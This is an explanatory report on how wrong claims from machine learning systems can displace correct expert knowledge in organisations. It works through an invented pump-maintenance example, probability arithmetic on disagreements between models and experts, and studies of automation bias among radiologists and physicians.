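# How wrong claims from machine learning systems can displace correct knowledge in organisations

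## What organisational knowledge is and what it means to displace it

Organisational knowledge is what an organisation acts on as true. For example, a hospital acts on beliefs about which patients need urgent care, a bank on beliefs about who will repay a loan, and a factory on beliefs about why its machines break. Staff used to get these beliefs from experience, training and each other. Many now also get them from machine learning systems, which forecast failures, score applications and draft reports. Some of their outputs are wrong, and sometimes a wrong output replaces a correct belief that staff held.

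"Knowledge" has a looser meaning here than in philosophy, where a false belief cannot count as knowledge. Here it includes false beliefs, because an organisation can act on one for years. This looser meaning lets us ask how an incorrect belief replaces a correct one.

### Where an organisation keeps what it knows

Much of the research on organisational knowledge goes back to *Organizational Learning* by Levitt and March (1988), a review of how firms and public agencies learn. On their account, people draw a lesson from an event and build it into a routine, which then guides what others do. Their "routines" include forms, rules, procedures, conventions and technologies, as well as the beliefs and codes that surround them. Suppose a workshop once lost a motor to dirty oil. Its checklist now includes changing the oil every three months, and a new mechanic does this without ever hearing about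 the motor. Routines pass on the lesson without the history, as Levitt and March put it, which is why they survive the departure of the people who wrote them. It is also why the new mechanic cannot tell from the checklist whether the lesson was sound.

Lessons are also kept in documents, files and rule books, in the stories colleagues tell, and in people's heads. Sources disagree about how much weight to give to what individuals know. Argote (2011), in *Organizational learning research*, holds that an organisation has learned something only when the knowledge exists beyond the individual, in a tool, a routine or a network of colleagues who know whom to ask, so that others can reach it after that person leaves. *Managing Organizational Learning Cycles*, an article for managers in The Systems Thinker, gives more weight to individuals. It compares a hypothetical firm that loses all its records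 overnight with one that loses all its people, and concludes that the second is worse off because files capture only a small fraction of what its staff knew. The wider view, which includes what individuals know, is more useful for this report. An expert's unwritten belief guides the organisation as long as she does the work or others ask her, and unwritten beliefs are easy to displace.

Software is the newest place for organisations to store knowledge. In 1988 Levitt and March observed that computers made routines cheaper to record and more reliable to retrieve, and the reliability worried them. Someone who has to ask around for a procedure gets some casual checking along the way, and an automated system removes it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on generative AI and human capability, describes an assistant that a company rolled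 out to 5,172 customer-support agents. Developers had trained it on text from the top performers. It raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, and newer agents learned the job faster. The software spread correct knowledge from a few good agents to everybody else, and software can spread a wrong claim in the same way.

Subgroups within an organisation keep their own versions of events, which Levitt and March call deviant memories, and these come back into use when power shifts. Organisations also learn things that were never true. In "superstitious learning", people feel strongly that experience has taught them something but are wrong about how actions and outcomes are linked, as happens when technicians work with new equipment. So the fair comparison for a machine learning system is with an organisation that already believes some false things.

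### What people take from a machine learning system

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes from examples. To link sensor readings to faults, programmers write a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit past cases, rather than writing the rule themselves. Often those cases carry labels that the developers treat as correct answers, such as the cause of failure that a mechanic typed into a repair log. Developers call these labels the ground truth and score the model against them, although the cause in the log can differ from what actually went wrong with the machine. Other systems need no labels and flag readings that look unlike the rest. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, learn from very large bodies of text to produce likely continuations, and developers train them further to answer questions and follow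 instructions.

A model-derived claim is a statement about the world that someone takes from a machine learning system. For example, an output of 0.87 becomes a claim only when someone, such as a planner, reads it as "this pump is about to fail".

Predictions are the most obvious source of claims. People can usually find out whether a prediction was right by waiting, unless somebody acts on it first. If a pump is predicted to fail on day thirty and mechanics strip it down on day ten, nobody will find out whether it would have failed.

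Explanations are harder to check. An explanation gives the reasons for a prediction, and comes either from the system itself or from a separate tool that computes which inputs mattered most. In *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI* (2022), a study of faults in rotating machines, the tool showed which vibration frequencies the model had relied on. For mechanical looseness, these were multiples of the shaft's rotation frequency, especially three times that frequency, which agreed with what human analysts know about this fault. Such an explanation describes which inputs affected the model's output, but readers take it as a description of the machine. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) argue in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* that explanations built from lists of features look like causal accounts, and that decision-makers fill the gaps with what they already believed. Their field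 experiment found that this led to confirmation bias.

Explanations can also give people new beliefs. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) discusses a model that detects deceptive reviews and highlights the word "Chicago" as a sign of deception, which no human reader would have guessed. A reader comes to believe this in the same way whether the pattern is real or an accident of the training data, so the new belief may be false.

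A prediction can be right even if its explanation is wrong or misunderstood. *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022) tested experts on a tool that predicts the outcome of a business process from the steps completed so far. Some of them misread the tool's plots but chose the right action by coincidence. A good result is therefore weak evidence that the belief behind it is correct.

Generated text is the remaining source. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models produce fluent, convincing answers without the processes by which people form, test and revise beliefs. How far this applies to assistants that look up and compare sources is debatable. Either way, a wrong sentence can read just as well as a right one. Generated text can also go straight into a manual, whereas someone has to interpret a score first.

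### One pump, several stories

In an invented example, one type of pump at a chemical plant keeps failing. Marta, the senior maintenance technician, knows that the plant's solvent attacks the rubber shaft seal. The seal swells and leaks, fluid gets into the bearing, the bearing wears, and only then does the pump start to vibrate. Her remedy is a seal made of a different material. The pumps' sensors measure vibration but not the state of the seal. A model trained on their readings predicts failures well, and its explanation tool ranks vibration as the most important input. A planner concludes that vibration causes the failures and has the mechanics realign the shafts.

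The planner's reading is reasonable and would be correct on a different pump. Pumps & Systems, a trade magazine, calls seals the most common cause of pump downtime, but adds that the seal is often not at fault and lists vibration among the other causes. Elsewhere it names vibration and leaks together as signs that a failure is close.

The setting is realistic. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, studied the customer service division of a pump manufacturer, whose monitoring software combines hand-written threshold rules with a machine learning component that flags unusual readings. Technicians and data analysts work out together why the component flagged something, and the analysts do not assume that every flag means a fault. When the group understands the cause, it adds a rule to the rule-based software. Herrmann presents this as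 good practice, and it mostly is, because two kinds of expert look at each case. However, it also means that one interpretation of a model's output can become a standing rule in only a few steps.

At the invented plant, the planner changes the repair checklist from "replace seal" to "realign shaft", and the mechanics follow it. Displacement happens when a correct belief that guided the organisation stops doing so because a wrong model-derived claim has taken its place. Marta may be as sure of the seal as ever, but her belief has been displaced because it no longer determines how the pumps are repaired. A person adopts a model-derived claim by coming to believe it or by acting on it, so even a mechanic who privately agrees with Marta adopts the claim by realigning the shaft. Her view survives as one of those deviant memories, so the team could still recover it.

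The planner expects Marta to take the attitude that philosophers call preemptionism, the view that someone who meets an authority should let the authority's belief replace her own reasons, not merely weigh it alongside them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sets out a standard objection, which is that the authority may not have considered some of the other person's reasons. Marta, for example, has seen the swollen seals in the scrap bin, and the model has no input for them.

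Now suppose Marta is wrong, and vibration from a misaligned shaft has been destroying the seals. Everything else is the same, including the new checklist and her objections. In this case the team has learned something, and the change has done no harm. People in the workshop could not tell the two cases apart, so calling either one displacement requires an independent way to establish who was right about the pump.

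At a new plant where nobody has worked on this type of pump, an engineer might ask an assistant to draft the maintenance manual and then file a draft that wrongly gives vibration as the cause. This would be contamination without displacement, because nobody there held a correct belief that could be displaced. Contamination occurs when a wrong model-derived claim enters the organisation's records, whether or not anyone there held the correct belief. Both happened in the original story because the planner rewrote the checklist. If he had only given the order aloud, he would have displaced the correct belief without contaminating the records. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI inside companies, makes a related distinction between a chatbot without memory, which may give a wrong answer once, and a system with unmanaged memory, which can store the answer and reuse it across users and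 teams.

Organisations can also lose knowledge without a model being involved. If an employee retires and nobody has written down what she knew about a solvent, her team goes back to guessing. This is knowledge loss, in which correct knowledge disappears whether or not anything replaces it. Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004) noted in *Remembrance of Things Past?* that researchers had paid comparatively little attention to this kind of forgetting. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, classifies forgetting by whether it is accidental or intentional and whether the knowledge is entrenched or new. Accidental forgetting includes the decay of old knowledge and the failure to capture new knowledge. Intentional forgetting includes unlearning and the avoidance of bad habits, and it can benefit an organisation. Displacement looks like healthy unlearning to someone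 who accepts a model's wrong claim, but the belief they gave up was correct.

People can lose knowledge even when the model makes no mistakes. Riva and colleagues cite a formal model in which accurate AI recommendations reduce people's effort to learn until shared general knowledge erodes, and they call this a theoretical possibility that nobody has observed in an organisation. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of the "knowledge collapse" hypothesis, is similarly cautious, because the predicted collapse depends on how much people cut their effort when AI helps them, and the hypothesis comes without a measurement of that. Displacement always involves a wrong claim, and the correct knowledge must still be present when that claim arrives. If Marta retires in May and the vibration claim arrives in June, the claim fills a gap rather than displacing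 her knowledge, and the planner has no one left to ask.

In the last variant, a mechanic on the night shift sees the vibration ranking and realigns one pump, which leaks by morning. Marta fits a new seal and the team carries on as before. This is a single bad decision. It would be displacement if the belief behind it guided the next repair. The Systems Thinker uses the term "situational learning" for cases where people deal with a problem and carry nothing over to the next one. This is usually a weakness, but here it protects the team. A careless correction can obscure the difference between a bad decision and displacement, because organisations often store an incident as one more prohibition, as *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) points out. A rule such as "Do not realign pump 7" would leave the belief about vibration in place for every other pump.

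### The argument in five premises

The case for taking displacement seriously runs as follows.

1. A model is sometimes wrong where an expert is right.
2. People adopt the wrong claim.
3. The claim spreads to others faster than they correct it.
4. The claim gains authority over the rival knowledge.
5. Ordinary correction fails.

Therefore wrong model-derived claims can lastingly displace correct knowledge.

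At the plant, the first premise is about the pump and the second is about the planner. One reason to expect the second is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. The third premise is about numbers and speed, and the classic tool for studying it is James March's 1991 simulation, in which members learn from and contribute to a shared set of beliefs that he called the organisational code. The fourth is about standing, specifically whether the organisation's "regime of knowing" favours the dashboard over Marta. This regime is the organisation's working rules about what is worth knowing, how to find it out and who may decide. The fifth is that the pumps keep failing and even this does not lead people back to the seal.

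These premises are separate, and each needs its own evidence. An experiment in which volunteers follow bad advice for twenty minutes supports the second premise but not the fourth. This distinction matters because Riva and colleagues found that research on generative AI mostly measures individual performance over minutes to weeks, and that writers largely infer the effects on organisations.

The conclusion says "can", and for that it is enough that all five steps sometimes occur together. How often they do is a further question, and a little arithmetic shows what it depends on. Let *p*₁ be the chance that a given claim is wrong where an expert is right, and let each later *p* be the chance of the next step given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of lasting displacement is then

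*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

With invented values of 0.1 for the first step and 0.5 for each of the others, about six claims in a thousand end in lasting displacement. If any one value is low, the overall rate stays low even when the others are high.

For the same reason, review can break the chain at any of the five points. A team can test the model against Marta before buying it, have someone check a claim before it reaches the checklist, give the expert a formal say, or trace and withdraw the claim afterwards. How well this works depends largely on the catch rate and provenance. The catch rate is the share of wrong claims that a reviewer detects. Provenance is the record of where a claim came from, who checked it and what it rests on. Without that record, nobody can find the checklists that a withdrawn claim has reached. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong claims before adoption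 would halve the total if the other chances stayed the same, but they may not. The words "Checked by engineering" on the new checklist would make the vibration claim harder for Marta to overturn, so a weak review could lower *p*₂ and raise *p*₄.

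## When a model and an expert disagree, which is right

The first premise, which few people would deny, is that a model is sometimes wrong where an expert is right. Displacement depends on how often this happens compared with the opposite case, where the model is right and the expert is wrong, and on whether people in the organisation can tell which case they are in.

### The arithmetic of a disagreement

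Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether a pump will fail within a month. The model answers correctly with probability *a* and the expert with probability *b*. Suppose for now that their errors are independent, so that a wrong answer from the model tells us nothing about whether the expert is wrong too. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The model alone is right with probability *a*(1 − *b*), and the expert alone with probability *b*(1 − *a*). When they disagree, the chance that the model is right is therefore

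*a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)].

Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an expert answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. Only the model is right in 18% of cases and only the expert in 8%, so they disagree in 26% of cases, and the model is right in 69% of those. This is lower than the model's overall accuracy because most of its correct answers fall in the 72% of cases where the expert is also right and there is no disagreement. An organisation that always follows the model overrules a correct expert in 8% of all cases.

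These figures are averages, and a model can do much worse on an unusual kind of case. Suppose 5% of the pumps at Marta's plant handle the solvent that attacks the seals, and the model's accuracy falls to 0.6 on these pumps while Marta's stays at 0.8. Only the model is right in 12% of these cases, and only Marta is right in 32%, so the model is right in only 27% of their disagreements. This doesn't show in the overall score, because a model with just under 92% accuracy on the other pumps still averages 90%.

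Something similar may happen in breast cancer screening. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists read each of 15,356 women's mammograms without seeing the software's result. The software flagged 102 of the 115 cancers and an average radiologist about 88. Among the 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, the software flagged 8 and the average radiologist about 10, but 12 cases are too few to show that the software is worse at finding this type. Among the 14 lobular cancers, the software flagged 13 and the average radiologist 7.

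In the original example, the model and the expert also give the same wrong answer in 2% of cases, so comparing their answers cannot reveal these errors. Lehnen and colleagues' figures have the same problem. Two radiologists plus the software had a sensitivity of 100%, meaning that they found every cancer, but the count includes only cancers that at least one of the three had flagged. Some of the cancers that all three missed surface between screening rounds. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* re-examined the earlier mammograms of patients with such cancers in a Swiss programme, and radiologists judged that screening had potentially missed 31.1% of the cancers.

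### When their errors are correlated

Assuming that the expert and the model err independently simplified the arithmetic, but a case that is hard for an expert is often hard for a model too, especially if both look at the same image or the model learned from experts' labels. In the last column of this table, the accuracies are still 0.9 and 0.8, but the expert and the model are both wrong in 6% of cases instead of 2%.

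| | Independent errors | Rare subgroup | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 48% | 76% |
| Only the model right | 18% | 12% | 14% |
| Only the expert right | 8% | 32% | 4% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| Model right when they disagree | 69% | 27% | 78% |

When the model's and the expert's errors are correlated, following the model overrides a correct expert less often, because the expert alone is right in only 4% of cases. The model is also right in a larger share of the remaining disagreements. However, shared errors are three times as common, and nobody has a reason to look for them. The net gain from following the model is still ten percentage points, because it always equals *a* − *b*.

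*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* reports on 454 cancers in the other breast of women who had already had cancer in one. Working from mammograms, the radiologists and the software both found 205, the software alone found 66, the radiologists alone found 38, and both missed 145. Doctors knew about those 145 because they had also used ultrasound, MRI and other examinations. If the radiologists' and the software's misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 85.

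The correlation is weaker in some other tasks. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a fine-tuned language model with the majority view of senior experts on 89 items. Both were wrong on 20, close to the number expected if their errors were independent. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the errors of people and a model had a correlation of 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The correlation between two different models was 0.60, so a model reviewing another model's work may miss more of its errors than a person would.

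Agreement between an expert and a model is also weaker evidence when both rely partly on the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies people who miss this overlap and treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, a mistake called correlation neglect. In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of sick people and 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the chance that the patient is sick is 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83.1%. If the AI system reads the same scan as the doctor and always flags the same patients, its flag adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5%, but a doctor who neglects the correlation believes it is 83.1%.

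Their general model starts from a pool of clues about some quantity that a person wants to estimate. The person has some of the clues and the AI has some, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Each source has a precision, which is higher the less its estimates scatter around the truth. Let τ₀ be the precision of what the person believed at the outset, τ_H that of her own clues, τ_A that of the AI, and *T* the sum of all three. If she neglects the correlation, her expected squared error is

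1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*².

The first term is the error she would have if the sources were independent, and the second is the extra error from overlap. If τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, her error on her own is 0.5. Adding an AI with a precision of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.7 raises her error to 0.512. If the AI's precision is 1 instead, her error falls to 0.489. In general, the AI always helps her when she already has less than half of its clues. When she has more than half, it helps only if it is precise enough, and a less precise AI increases her error. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with the AI than without it.

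This result is theoretical, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real domains to future work. It still suggests whom the planner at the plant should listen to. If he has been studying vibration charts, a model trained on the same readings mostly repeats what he knows, so its agreement should not make him much more confident. Marta has seen the seals, so her disagreement gives him more new information than the model's agreement does.

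### What an accuracy score rests on

Small errors in the values used for *a* and *b* can change the formula's result considerably. If the model's true accuracy is 0.8 rather than 0.9, it is right in 50% of the disagreements instead of 69%. At 0.7, it is right in 37%.

The ground truth used to score a model can be wrong. Suppose mechanics logged one failure in five under the wrong cause. A model that reproduces the log perfectly scores 100% but is right only 80% of the time. A model that always identifies the true cause scores 80%. A buyer who relied on these scores would choose the worse model.

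For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent eleven months in 2019 following 23 managers in a US hospital's radiology department, who ran into this problem while assessing five image-recognition tools. Most of the managers also practised as radiologists. They looked first at each tool's AUC, a common score for such models that gives the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The managers also checked who had supplied the labels.

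| Tool | Reported score | What the labels came from | After the hospital's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists' assessments | Went forward |
| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | 0.90–0.97 for 13 disease categories, 0.85 for one | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Went forward |
| Outlining brain tumours | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions (a measure similar to AUC) | Outlines by one of four experts, which a neuroradiologist revised | Went forward |
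| Cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies within 120 days | Unclear |
| Cancer on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a physician's diagnosis after a year | Unclear |

The managers then tried the tools on the hospital's own cases and compared the results with labels mostly from their own radiologists. All five tools disappointed them. One manager complained that the brain tumour tool's outline "takes half the scalp with it". When the managers looked for reasons, they found that the tools used much less evidence than a radiologist does. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and none of the patient's clinical details. The mammogram tool's reported score was 0.11 higher than the radiologists', but the developers had not given those radiologists the patient's earlier images, which they would always consult in practice. The developers left the images out to make the comparison fair to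 the software, but this made *b* in the formula too low.

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Know-what is the part of an expert's knowledge that people can write down, such as the diagnosis on a label. Know-how is the practice that leads to it, such as comparing old images, weighing a patient's history and knowing when to order another test. The tools learned to match inputs to these labels, and their scores measured how well they did so. The labels contained none of the know-how that radiologists depend on in uncertain cases.

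The trials do not show that the radiologists were right whenever a tool disagreed with them. The mammogram tool's developers used biopsies as ground truth, while the hospital used one radiologist's judgement, which is weaker evidence. Some of the tool's apparent errors may therefore have been the radiologist's. The managers came to recognise this problem, and one admitted that she had no idea how good the department's experts were. The study does show that a hospital can have little idea how a tool will perform on its own patients, even when the tool's published score is high.

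Experts' accuracy also depends on how researchers measure it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares readings of the same 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In the original screening, radiologists flagged 64% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women. In the later study, where cancer was far more common than usual, radiologists flagged 84% and cleared only 67%. Software reading the mammograms on its own flagged 69% and cleared 96%. It found more cancers than the radiologists in the original screening, but far fewer than those in the later study.

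A tool can also get credit for a correct result when it has located the problem incorrectly. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes five breasts with eight malignant lesions between them. The software gave each breast a high enough score to recall the patient, so someone evaluating it by breast would count five successes. But it failed to locate four of the eight lesions correctly.

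### Experts are often wrong too

The strongest objection to worrying about displacement is that experts make many mistakes, so replacing their beliefs often helps. In the first example, always following the model corrects the expert in 18% of cases and overwrites a correct answer in 8%, which raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. An organisation that ignored the model would keep more than two errors for every correct answer it saved.

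Evidence from screening supports the objection. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compares women in Germany screened with AI support with a control group, adjusting for differences between them. Screening found 6.7 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further tests. Lehnen and colleagues also calculated that if their software had replaced one of the two radiologists, screening would have found ten cancers that both radiologists missed, and missed four or five that they had found. This ratio is close to the 18 to 8 in the example, although the difference in overall sensitivity was not statistically significant.

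The managers in Lebovitz and colleagues' study went ahead with the brain tumour tool despite its errors because one of them considered the existing method of measuring tumours "horrible" and thought almost anything would improve on it. In language tasks, the expert's advantage can be small. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of items. These people were online participants rather than specialists, so the figure is a poor guide to what an expert like Marta would add. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* compared a model with senior experts and found that the model alone was right on 32 items and the experts alone on 13.

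I think the objection defeats any general rule that experts should make the final decision, but it does not make the 8% harmless, for two reasons. The first is that some errors do more harm than others. In the example, following the model stops being worthwhile once overwriting a correct answer does more than 2.25 times as much harm as leaving an error in place. Accuracy does not reflect such differences. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, radiologists found 69.9% of the cancers and software found 67.1%, but the software correctly cleared 93.0% of healthy women and the radiologists 77.6%. Because most women screened are healthy, the software's overall accuracy would be far higher even though it found no more cancers.

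The second reason is that organisations often adopt a general claim rather than a series of separate answers. If a planner follows the model's advice on each pump separately, its correct answers partly offset its wrong ones. But if he rewrites the checklist to say that vibration causes the failures, every repair depends on that one claim. If the claim is wrong, the model's accuracy on other questions doesn't improve the repairs.

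### What an organisation needs to know

When a model's claim replaces an expert's, an organisation needs evidence independent of both to tell whether the model corrected an error or displaced correct knowledge. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows why comparing the model with the expert is not enough, using the case of someone who knows how reliable her own judgement is and how closely the AI's forecasts match hers, but not how accurate those forecasts are. This is common, since a scientist can easily get a model's predictions for hundreds of experiments but has to run the experiments to find out whether the predictions were right.

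If she knew all three relationships, she could benefit from any new information in the forecasts. Without the third, she needs stronger assumptions to be sure that using the AI beats ignoring it. It is enough that the forecasts have some minimum link to the truth and that the AI's errors do not tend to go in the same direction as hers. If their errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be better, or her judgement worse, for her to be sure that using it helps. Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between human and language-model errors and found that it was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of survey experiments. On ForecastBench, a cautious combination of both forecasts did no better than the human forecasts after statistical adjustment.

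The model's stated confidence may not help decide which is right either. Xu and colleagues used it to choose when to follow a person instead of the model, which raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong.

The plant has a more direct method. The team records a diagnosis from Marta and one from the model, each made without access to the other, because the model's answer might change hers. A mechanic then opens the pump and records what has failed, and in what order if the parts show it. The team keeps separate tallies for each type of pump and fluid. It also opens some pumps on which Marta and the model agree, because that is the only way to find errors they share. It should also record the cost of each mistake.

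Even a small tally can be informative. Over twenty disagreements, the model would be right in about fourteen on average if the first example applied, and in about five for the solvent pumps. But the model and the expert disagree on only 44% of solvent pumps, so the team needs to diagnose about 45 of them to collect twenty disagreements. Solvent pumps make up 5% of the total, so this takes about 900 pump diagnoses in all. A team that pools every type of pump will have enough disagreements to trust the model long before it has enough about solvent pumps to see that the model fails there.

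## How wrong predictions and explanations change what people believe

The second premise is that people adopt wrong claims. Many experiments are relevant to this. In most of them, doctors, students or online volunteers answer questions while software gives them advice, some of it wrong. It is easy to conclude too much from the results, because wrong advice can affect a person in three different ways.

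A mechanic at the pump plant might realign one shaft because the software wrongly suggests it, and he may have forgotten the advice by the next morning. If he keeps realigning shafts after the plant switches the software off, the error has carried over into his own judgement. Marta already knew about the seal, so if she accepted the planner's view, she would be giving up a correct belief.

Evidence that people follow wrong advice does not show that they carry the error into later decisions, because they can copy an answer without learning anything from it. It also does not show that they gave up a correct belief, because many of them never knew the right answer.

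### Doctors who follow wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, recounts that researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among doctors using decision-support software. The review describes it as plausible that fluent language models make the bias worse, but reports no study that had tested this directly. Recent trials have shown the effects of giving doctors advice from a language model that contains errors.

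In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive error-free recommendations and planted errors in three of the six cases for the other half. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average score of 84.9% in the error-free group and 73.3% in the group given errors, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The score covered the physicians' conclusions and their reasoning, including the evidence they gave for and against each diagnosis. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and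 76.1% in the other group.

If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the three with errors would be about 28 points. The errors were subtle, but in the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) expected trained doctors to be able to identify them. About 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The flawed advice can't have misled those who never opened it, so its effect on those who did was probably larger than the average effect across the group.

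The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping one group rather than wrong advice harming the other. Studies with an unaided baseline suggest that wrong advice does reduce accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than they were alone. Jabbour and colleagues found the same with systematically biased recommendations, and *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

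Because the researchers planted the errors, the trial measures how doctors respond to wrong answers, not how often a current model would give them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial in which researchers planted errors in the same way in advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Among its 72 physicians, those who saw each recommendation with cues about its likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone.

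In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI system. The study used the system's real predictions, including its errors. Before starting, the radiologists were trained on the system and saw examples of its predictions. For each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung, they gave a probability from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how far each answer was from the value they treated as correct, then sorted the results by the size of the AI's error.

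| Distance of the AI's estimate from the correct value | Average effect of AI help on the radiologist's estimate |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points closer |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 points further away |
| 40 to 60 | 3.6 points further away |
| 60 to 80 | 6.6 points further away |
| Over 80 | 16.8 points further away |

The bottom row covers AI estimates such as a 95% chance of a collapsed lung for a patient who almost certainly doesn't have one. One such estimate does as much harm as about 25 accurate ones do good. These errors were rare, with 371 readings in the bottom row and 176,130 in the top one, so the figure for the bottom row is imprecise. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 24 points. Across all readings, the AI improved the radiologists' estimates by less than a tenth of a point on average, too little to distinguish from no effect.

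The estimates in the bottom row were all too high. When the AI's estimate was 20 to 60 points too low, the radiologists still did slightly better with it than without it. Perhaps they tended to overestimate the probabilities on their own, and a low estimate helped correct this. More accurate predictions helped more for eight of the 15 findings, but the trend was reversed for bacterial pneumonia and one other finding.

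### Whether experience protects people

At the plant, it matters a lot whether an experienced technician is harder to mislead than a planner. In Yu and colleagues' data, years of experience, a specialism in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict how much a radiologist gained or lost from the AI. But this result concerns the AI's overall effect, mostly in cases where its estimate was nearly right, so we can't infer from it how experienced radiologists respond when the advice is badly wrong.

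*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

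Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of these mammograms correctly. The experiment probably overstates how often this would happen in practice, because a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that is wrong on 30% of mammograms. The ten correct suggestions at the start are more realistic, since people also come to trust a good product when it is right for a long time before it makes a serious mistake.

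People with little experience may not notice AI's influence on them at all. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot exercise, second-year medical students did not reliably recognise whether the AI's influence was helping or harming them.

### Giving up a correct answer

A radiologist who gives a wrong rating after seeing wrong advice might have given a wrong rating without it. To show that someone gave up a correct answer, researchers have to record the answer before the advice appears. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology.

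Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the physician saw the answer from an assistant called CORA and the guideline and textbook passages it cited. CORA used Llama-4 Scout, a language model that a clinic can run on its own computers. Any mistakes in CORA's answers were its own. The physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

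Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 of the decisions, a physician who had started with the right answer saw a wrong one from CORA, and in 17 of these (35%) the physician gave up the right answer. When physicians had started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 64% of cases. They were almost twice as likely to change their minds when CORA was right as when it was wrong, so they were not following it blindly.

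They kept their own right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought that none of the cited passages supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought that at least one did. A passage can look supportive because it covers the right disease or drug, even if it doesn't contain the evidence that would settle the question. Similarly, an assistant that tells the planner to realign the shafts could cite a real page about vibration from the pump's manual. Because the page is on topic, the planner would have no reason to notice that it doesn't mention the solvent.

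These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which passages looked supportive. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who already doubted their own answer may have rated them more generously. That doubt would then explain both the rating and the switch. Some physicians might also have changed their answers on a second look without any advice. And a correct answer to a multiple-choice question can be a guess, so a physician who abandons one has not necessarily lost any knowledge.

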